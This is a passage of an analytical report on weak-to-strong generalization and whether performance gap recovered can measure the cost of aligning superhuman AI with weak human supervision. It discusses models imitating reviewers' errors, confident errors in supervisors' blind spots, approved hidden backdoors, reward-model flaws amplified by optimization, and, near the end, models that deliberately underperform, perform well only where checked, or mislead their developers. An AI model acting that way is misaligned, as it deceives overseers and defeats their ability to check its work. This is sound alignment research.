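When the supervisor is fixed, such as a person, and the ceiling on a task is already almost perfect, better students no longer widen the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The unrecovered share of that gap then depends only on how much of the supervisor's error the students copy. If each new student has all of its predecessor's features and some extra ones, it can reproduce more of the supervisor's mistakes, so the unrecovered share grows or stays level.

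A more capable student may instead need fewer features for the same task, and Dong and colleagues cite evidence that this is often true of better pretrained models. The overlap can't exceed the number of features the student uses. With a supervisor that uses 200 features and plenty of weak labels, the unrecovered share is therefore at most 50% for a student that uses 100 features and at most 10% for one that uses 20. If better models do need fewer features, the unrecovered share could shrink as models improve.

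The analysis by Yao and colleagues suggests that, in the simplest case, the share of the gap lost stays constant as the gap grows. If the supervisor's bias and the attraction of the correct answer stay the same, so does the guaranteed distance. Even then, the loss measured in pretraining compute would keep growing with the gap under the straight-line conversion.

Developers will also use more capable systems for harder work, which people judge less accurately. In the toy example by Xue and colleagues, the unrecovered share of the performance gap equals the supervisor's error, so it grows as the work gets harder for the supervisor, even though the student's features are perfect.

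Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on language tasks, fell on chess and stayed flat on reward modelling. A suitable assumption about features can explain any of these patterns after the fact. A theory useful for forecasting would have to predict in advance which pattern each task follows.

The existing tests were not designed to show whether feature overlap predicts what happens as students grow. In their main experiments with pretrained models, Charikar et al., Xue et al. and Dong et al. each kept one student and changed the supervisor. With superhuman systems, the supervisors will be the same people while the students change. A better test would train a series of ever larger students on one supervisor's labels and check whether feature overlap predicts the rise in performance gap recovered on language tasks and the fall on chess.

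Even if the test succeeded, the overlap measure would be hard to use with human supervisors. It needs no labels, which makes it useful for work that nobody can check, but it requires the supervisor's activations. Researchers can read those from a small language model, but they have no equivalent for a human reviewer.

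## Whether small models can stand in for human supervisors

The theories require measurements that nobody can take from a human reviewer, so any forecast for superhuman systems has to rest on the assumption that a small model supervising a large one is enough like a person supervising a superhuman system. In a talk recorded by the research organisation FAR.AI, Burns calls a set-up analogous if its results are "qualitatively similar" to the ones researchers would find in the future.

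If the auxiliary confidence loss beats plain fine-tuning today and still beats it on superhuman systems, the experiments will have been useful for finding techniques, even if performance gap recovered (PGR) has fallen from 80% to 40%. A cost estimate also needs the PGR value itself to carry over. When the student has 10,000 times the supervisor's pretraining compute, the straight-line conversion turns a PGR of 80% into a sixfold loss of compute and a PGR of 40% into a 250-fold loss.

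Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, call it unknown whether people can align superhuman models with their weaker feedback without degrading the models' capabilities. Burns and colleagues don't claim to know either. They list two main ways their experiments differ from the real problem, and both could make PGR too high. Imitating the supervisor may be unusually hard for their student models, and the right answer may be unusually easy to learn.

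### Students that can predict their supervisors

Suppose people label 10,000 statements as true or false and get 95% of them right. A student can fit these labels by learning which statements are true, or by learning which statements people believe. The two rules agree on 9,500 statements. On the other 500, the labels match what people believe, so they favour the wrong rule, and more labels add to that evidence. Alignment theorists call a model that has learned the second rule a human simulator. In a talk to OpenAI's developer community in February 2024, Izmailov said that extra training data can lower PGR for a similar reason.

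Students in the experiments avoid some of their supervisors' errors partly because they are bad at copying them. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, and Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models. But GPT-4's training data probably included little text written by its small supervisors, whereas future language models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including people's mistakes. They should be much better at predicting their human reviewers than GPT-4 was at predicting a GPT-2-level classifier.

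To see what happens when copying is easy, the team added the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked the student for its own. The student could match the weak label by repeating the supervisor's verdict. The table shows the average performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Training | Normal prompts | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 (± 0.003) |
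| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 (± 0.108) |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This matters because the confidence loss was the team's best defence against copying.

The test is deliberately extreme. A superhuman model would have to predict what its reviewers think, and it wouldn't always get this right. If a student repeats its supervisor's answer on a share m of typical items and gives its own best answer on the rest, then

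student's accuracy = m × supervisor's accuracy + (1 − m) × ceiling

and PGR is 1 − m. A PGR of 0.8 then corresponds to copying on 20% of items, and a PGR of 0.046 to copying on about 95%.

It is unclear how closely a future model would copy its supervisor's errors. In the experiments, larger students copied less, on chess and reward modelling as well as on the language tasks. In online discussions among alignment researchers, critics of the analogy between small models and human supervisors doubt that this trend will last. A computer has to be far more powerful than an old game console to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly. Similarly, a student might need to be much stronger than its supervisor to reproduce the supervisor's errors in detail, and GPT-4 may not be strong enough.

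A less extreme experiment could narrow the range. Researchers could first train the student to continue text that the supervisor wrote, then run the usual procedure. The student would then have learned from its supervisor's text, as language models learn from human text, but it would still have to predict the labels.

Developers can also train the student on correct labels for some questions that reviewers tend to get wrong but experts can answer, such as those about common misconceptions. The standard experiment leaves out this defence. These labels teach the student to give the true answer rather than the one reviewers believe. Collecting them adds to the development tax, and they help with superhuman work only if the student generalizes from them to errors that no expert has noticed.

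If future models imitate their supervisors' errors more easily and training doesn't prevent it, today's recovery rates are too high and the estimated alignment cost is too low. With a 10,000-fold compute gap between supervisor and student, a fall in performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.8 to 0.046 would raise the compute used from about 6 times to about 6,500 times what the student's performance requires.

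### Answers the student has already read

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form. They call this pretraining leakage. A superhuman model's pretraining data may contain no demonstrations of the abilities its developers want to bring out, because nobody has those abilities.

The prompting experiments tested what the largest models could do without training on the task. Most models did poorly when prompted, but with five correctly labelled examples the largest rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Scores fell when the examples carried weak labels instead, but the largest students still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both weak-label prompting and plain fine-tuning.

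Some readers concluded that leakage explains much of the reported recovery. If five examples are enough, the student already has the skill, and the supervisor only has to indicate which one to use. Izmailov described the supervisor's role similarly in the 2024 talk, saying that people would be unlocking something the model had already learned in pretraining. The disagreement is about whether superhuman skills will be as easy to unlock as the ability to answer school science questions.

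Burns and colleagues answer the leakage objection with an image experiment. Networks pretrained without category labels recovered 42% and 58% of the gap between AlexNet's performance and their own ceilings. GPT-4 recovered a similar share, about half, on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, so a PGR of that size doesn't require leakage. The image networks also couldn't be prompted, which rules out one easy way to elicit the answer.

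The image experiment doesn't settle the matter, though. People chose ImageNet's categories because they are visible in photographs, and a network that learns to tell pictures apart may separate many of those categories without any labels. Whether a program contains a hidden backdoor may not correspond to any distinction a model makes on its own. The team's alignment plan assumes that it will. One of its listed assumptions is that concepts such as honesty will be natural to a superhuman model, and that the model will extend them to new cases as people would want.

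Chess lies between the two, because the games the models had read did not reliably contain the best moves. The near-zero PGR with the smallest supervisors fits the idea that unseen answers are harder to bring out, but chess also differs from the language tasks in other ways, such as the number of possible answers.

How much leakage distorts the estimate depends on how a future system outperforms people. If it has the same knowledge as human experts but applies it more reliably than a tired, hurried reviewer, its pretraining data would contain the relevant knowledge, as GPT-4's did, and the language tasks are a fair model of the problem. If it instead reaches conclusions that nobody has written down, the language tasks make recovery look too easy and lead us to underestimate the alignment cost.

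### Skills learned by trial and error

The students in the first experiments on language, chess and reward modelling were all base models, which learned their abilities by predicting text. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might instead learn superhuman skills through reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that developers have used much more reinforcement learning since 2024.

A model that learned to program by running its code against tests can have skills that no text in its pretraining data demonstrates. A prompt will usually bring out those skills, because training rewarded the model for using them on request. The model's judgement about its own work may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues expected that a model able to write complicated code would also know whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor would only have to elicit this knowledge. This is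 plausible for a model that learned from people's code and their comments on it. But a model rewarded for passing tests learns what passes tests, and it might have only a vague representation of what the user wanted.

A vague representation in the student would not necessarily lower performance gap recovered (PGR), because the ceiling model starts from the same pretrained or reinforcement-trained model and its score could fall too. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student falls from 75% to 65%, and the ceiling falls from 90% to 70%. PGR is 50% before and after, even though the student's advantage over the supervisor shrinks from 15 points to 5.

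The change could also make the old rates too low. In the 2024 talk, Burns said that requiring the models to answer in a single pass, without reasoning step by step, was a simplification. A student that reasons can check a doubtful label against its own working. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, strong models that first solved the problems themselves did far better than ones that copied the supervisor's solutions.

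The closest thing to a test on a commercial model is Anthropic's unsuccessful trial with Claude Sonnet 4, but one trial of one method can't show what reinforcement learning changed. The growth of reinforcement learning makes the 2023 rates less informative, though it isn't yet clear whether they are too high or too low.

### People in place of the small model

Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy directly by having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models and checking whether the results look similar. The later replications have all used models as supervisors, and no test with people seems to have been published.

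One reason to use small models is convenience. The team lists as an advantage that experiments run quickly because nobody has to recruit people. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using human supervisors. If one label takes a minute, 10,000 labels take 167 hours, which costs about $3,300 at $20 an hour. Adults with no training in the subject could do the labelling instead of children.

Such a test could show that the existing rates are too low. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains weak-to-strong generalization by complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some items right that the other gets wrong. Its example is a student that scores 60%, learns from a supervisor that scores 70%, and ends up at 75%. If the two models' errors are independent, then out of 100 items, both are right on 42, only the supervisor on 28, only the student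 on 18, and neither on 12. At least one of them is right on 88 items, so combining their knowledge could produce a score of 75%. If the supervisor is also right on every item the student gets right, at least one of them is right on only 70 items, and combining their knowledge can't improve on the supervisor's score.

The study covers 12 pairs of open models and 15 of the original language tasks. It tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the student's gain. People and language models learn very differently, so a human reviewer and a model might complement each other better than two language models trained on much the same text.

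On the other hand, a model that has read people's mistakes can represent them, and students copy the errors they can represent. Li and Cai give a two-dimensional example with two versions. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the direction of the supervisors' largest error. Human reviewers as accurate as a small model could therefore still produce a very different PGR.

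Unlike a small classifier, people can also skip an item, look something up or ask the model to explain itself. When an audience member described the method as passing alignment from a weak model to a strong one, Burns replied that the weak supervisors would actually be people, and guessed that people would do better than a weak model. If he is right, the experiments overstate the alignment cost.

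But the small models had trained on correct answers to the same kind of question, an advantage that reviewers of superhuman work won't have. When Jeon and colleagues removed that advantage by giving the supervisor unfamiliar photographs, PGR sometimes fell close to zero.

An experiment with human supervisors needs a source of correct answers. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a task where experts can check the result. Researchers could calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) in the usual way, using the non-experts' labels as the weak labels and the experts' labels as the ground truth. People would then replace the small model, but the student would still not outperform the experts.

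Testing a student that is better than every human expert requires a task where a machine can supply the correct answers, such as chess. Club players could judge which of two moves is better, a network that learned chess by playing against itself could train on their judgements, and a strong engine could score the result. The network would have seen no human games, so the experiment would also avoid pretraining leakage. The results might still not carry over to tasks such as judging honesty, which no engine can score.

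### How wide a gap people would have to bridge

Burns and colleagues plan to align the first model that can automate alignment research, then have it work on aligning far more capable models. They assume that this first model will be only moderately superhuman, so that weak supervision has to bridge at most about four orders of magnitude of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. The models they studied span a wider range, seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute.

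The experiments seem to cover more than the necessary range of gaps between supervisor and model, but nobody can measure how many steps a system is ahead of its human reviewers, because people have no pretraining compute. The number would also vary by task. A model might be one step ahead at summarising a meeting and six steps ahead at finding security flaws, and the security flaws may matter more.

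The plan also needs time, and Burns and colleagues assume that progress is gradual enough for developers to finish the research using somewhat superhuman models. A four-step range lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold a year. Developers who haven't finished by then would have to supervise systems across a wider gap, where the loss could be larger than estimated.

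Other features of the experiments make their results too pessimistic about human supervision. On the language tasks, PGR was higher with more capable supervisors, and people are better judges of most things than a GPT-2-level model. A more accurate supervisor is also closer to the ceiling, so the student has less of a gap to recover. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 99%, the student's shortfall can't exceed 9 points unless it does worse than the reviewers.

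Developers could also avoid collecting labels on the hardest tasks by training a model to follow instructions on many tasks that people can judge. Some participants in the online discussions expect such a model to follow instructions on harder tasks too, because "follow the instruction unless the task is too hard for people" would be a strange rule to learn from that data.

There is some evidence that training on easy work carries over to hard work. In one set of experiments, researchers rated an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently got it right. They then trained models on correct labels for the easier items and tested them on all items. Large models often did well, although accuracy generally rose when the training set included harder items. In chess, however, training on easy puzzles brought no improvement on the hardest ones. If instruction-following does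 carry over from easy work to hard work, the loss from weak labels on hard work is a poor measure of the performance developers would actually give up for alignment.

### Work with no answer key

When a system outperforms everyone at a task and no machine can check its work, nobody has ground-truth labels. Without them, nobody can train the baseline model that the shortfall is measured against, so it is doubtful that the shortfall is an alignment tax at all. Nobody can check whether a forecast of performance gap recovered (PGR) was correct either.

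Burns and colleagues suggest some properties that researchers might measure without labels. The student should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, training should not have to change the student much to produce its answers, and those answers should be consistent with one another. Consistency is the easiest to test. Suppose a student judges the claims "this program is safe" and "this program is not safe" separately, and accepts both for 6% of programs. At least one of the two answers is wrong for each of those programs, so at least 3% of all its answers are wrong.

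Passing a consistency test is only a minimum requirement. A student could pass by being consistently wrong, and a human simulator would pass wherever people make consistent mistakes. Disagreement with the supervisor is no more reliable as a guide, because a student worse than its supervisor will also disagree with it.

The team also asks whether researchers could measure the error at many smaller gaps and extrapolate. Choosing the task is difficult because PGR followed different trends on different tasks. Extrapolating from the language tasks would suggest that alignment gets easier as models grow, while extrapolating from chess would suggest that it gets harder.

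Some questions may have no correct label. The plan assumes that developers can align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. A critic in the online discussions doubted that such a researcher could avoid those questions, and asked how anyone would know that it had answered them well. Another participant replied that the researcher might work only on uncontroversial problems, such as extending life or making money. PGR is undefined for a question without a correct answer, so the estimate leaves out the work of dealing with questions of value.

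### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

PGR depends on how many answers are right, and two students with the same PGR can make very different mistakes. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for mistakes that a supervisor would struggle to catch. They used Llama models and two public datasets of human preferences between pairs of answers, mostly about harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF).

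The team split each dataset into three equal parts. The weak model learned from human preferences on the first part and then relabelled the second. The strong model learned from those labels, and the team used the third part for testing. They trained each model either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations for each dataset.

The measure uses a confidence score based on how much more probable a model finds the answer people preferred than the one they rejected. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a lower score means the model prefers the wrong answer. A blind-spot error is one where the strong model is confidently wrong (a score below 0.25) and the weak model supervising it is unsure (a score between 0.25 and 0.75). The team calls this "blind-spot deception", but the measure doesn't require any intent to deceive. The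 table gives blind-spot errors as a share of all the strong model's errors.

| Weak model | Strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

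If a strong model gets 200 of 1,000 items wrong, a 45.7% share of blind-spot errors means about 91 of them, and a 0.2% share means fewer than one. The model's accuracy, and therefore its PGR, is the same in both cases.

With the same supervisor, the strong model trained by reinforcement learning always recovered the larger share of the performance gap. The worst combination of supervisor and strong model differed between the datasets, so the supervisor's training also matters. The share recovered rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one.

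Part of that relationship is probably built into the measure. In the setting with a 0.2% share, the variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if the confidence scores centre near 0.5, a score below 0.25 is more than two standard deviations from the middle. In the setting with a 45.7% share, the standard deviation is about 0.30, and such scores are common. The low shares among supervised students may mainly reflect scores that seldom move far from the middle, rather than less harmful errors. Osooli and colleagues call the results exploratory because they cover only eight settings and one family of models.

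They point out that the measure needs no ceiling model. It does need correct labels to identify wrong answers. Without them, a developer could still list the items on which the student is confident and the supervisor unsure. But a strong model can also add the most to its supervisor's knowledge on these items. The list would therefore contain some of the student's most valuable answers along with its worst mistakes, and experts would have to sort them. This checking belongs in the development tax, which PGR leaves out.

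### Rare errors and errors that training seeks out

PGR also weighs every error equally. Suppose a supervisor classifies 90% of programs correctly, the ceiling is 99% and the student scores 98.1%, so PGR is 90%. The test has 10,000 programs, ten of which contain a deliberately hidden backdoor. If the student misses all ten, its accuracy is only 0.1 points lower than if it had caught them, and its PGR about 1 point lower, but a developer who relied on it would approve every backdoor.

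Burns and colleagues write that aligning superhuman models will take an extremely high degree of trust, which good benchmark scores alone can't provide. In the 2024 talk, Burns asked whether it matters if people mislabel 1% of examples, and said the team didn't yet understand this well. The answer may depend on which examples are mislabeled, since a student model can learn to approve a kind of backdoor if reviewers consistently approve it.

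Reinforcement learning can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it above all the others. In a test on random pairs, about 0.2% of comparisons include a bad answer, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, this lowers PGR by at most 2 points. The table shows how often the reward model would pick a bad answer when choosing from more attempts.

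| Answers the assistant tries | Chance that the reward model picks a bad one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning moves an assistant towards whatever scores highest, which has a similar effect to picking the best of 10,000 answers. Wen and colleagues saw this effect with human judges, who accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained on human feedback. Reward models trained on correct labels also have flaws, so the question is whether weak supervision adds more.

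Burns and colleagues' plan assumes that developers can either make the elicited abilities robust enough to optimize against or get by with little optimization. If neither is possible, the alignment cost would be large despite a high PGR. The developer would have to stop training early and accept a less capable assistant, or keep paying for new labels as the assistant finds new flaws.

### Models that hold back

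The three scores in the formula measure ability only if each model gives its best answers. Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be highly intelligent but not highly agentic, meaning that they won't have long-term goals, and so won't pretend to be aligned. If they are wrong, a model might deliberately do worse than it can.

The effect on PGR depends on where the model holds back. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 90% at its best. PGR is 33%. If the ceiling model holds back and scores 72%, PGR rises to 83%, although the student is no better and the experiment no longer shows the model's full ability. If only the student holds back, PGR falls and alignment looks harder than it is. A model could also do its best only where people can check the answers. Every measured PGR would then be accurate but uninformative about the work that people can't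 check.

In the team's plan, developers start with a base model, elicit its abilities and use them to build an aligned model, which may be agentic. The assumption that they can start from the base model is easier to accept for a model that has only learned to predict text than for one that has also had long reinforcement learning on extended tasks. The base model doesn't yet have the abilities that come from reinforcement learning, so developers can't elicit them from it.

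Burns offered a partial reply in the 2024 talk. A model that is actively lying should know that it is, so developers could try to elicit an honest report instead of judging for themselves whether it is lying. But the training that elicits the report uses the same weak labels and the same model. A model already willing to mislead its developers could also mislead them in that report.
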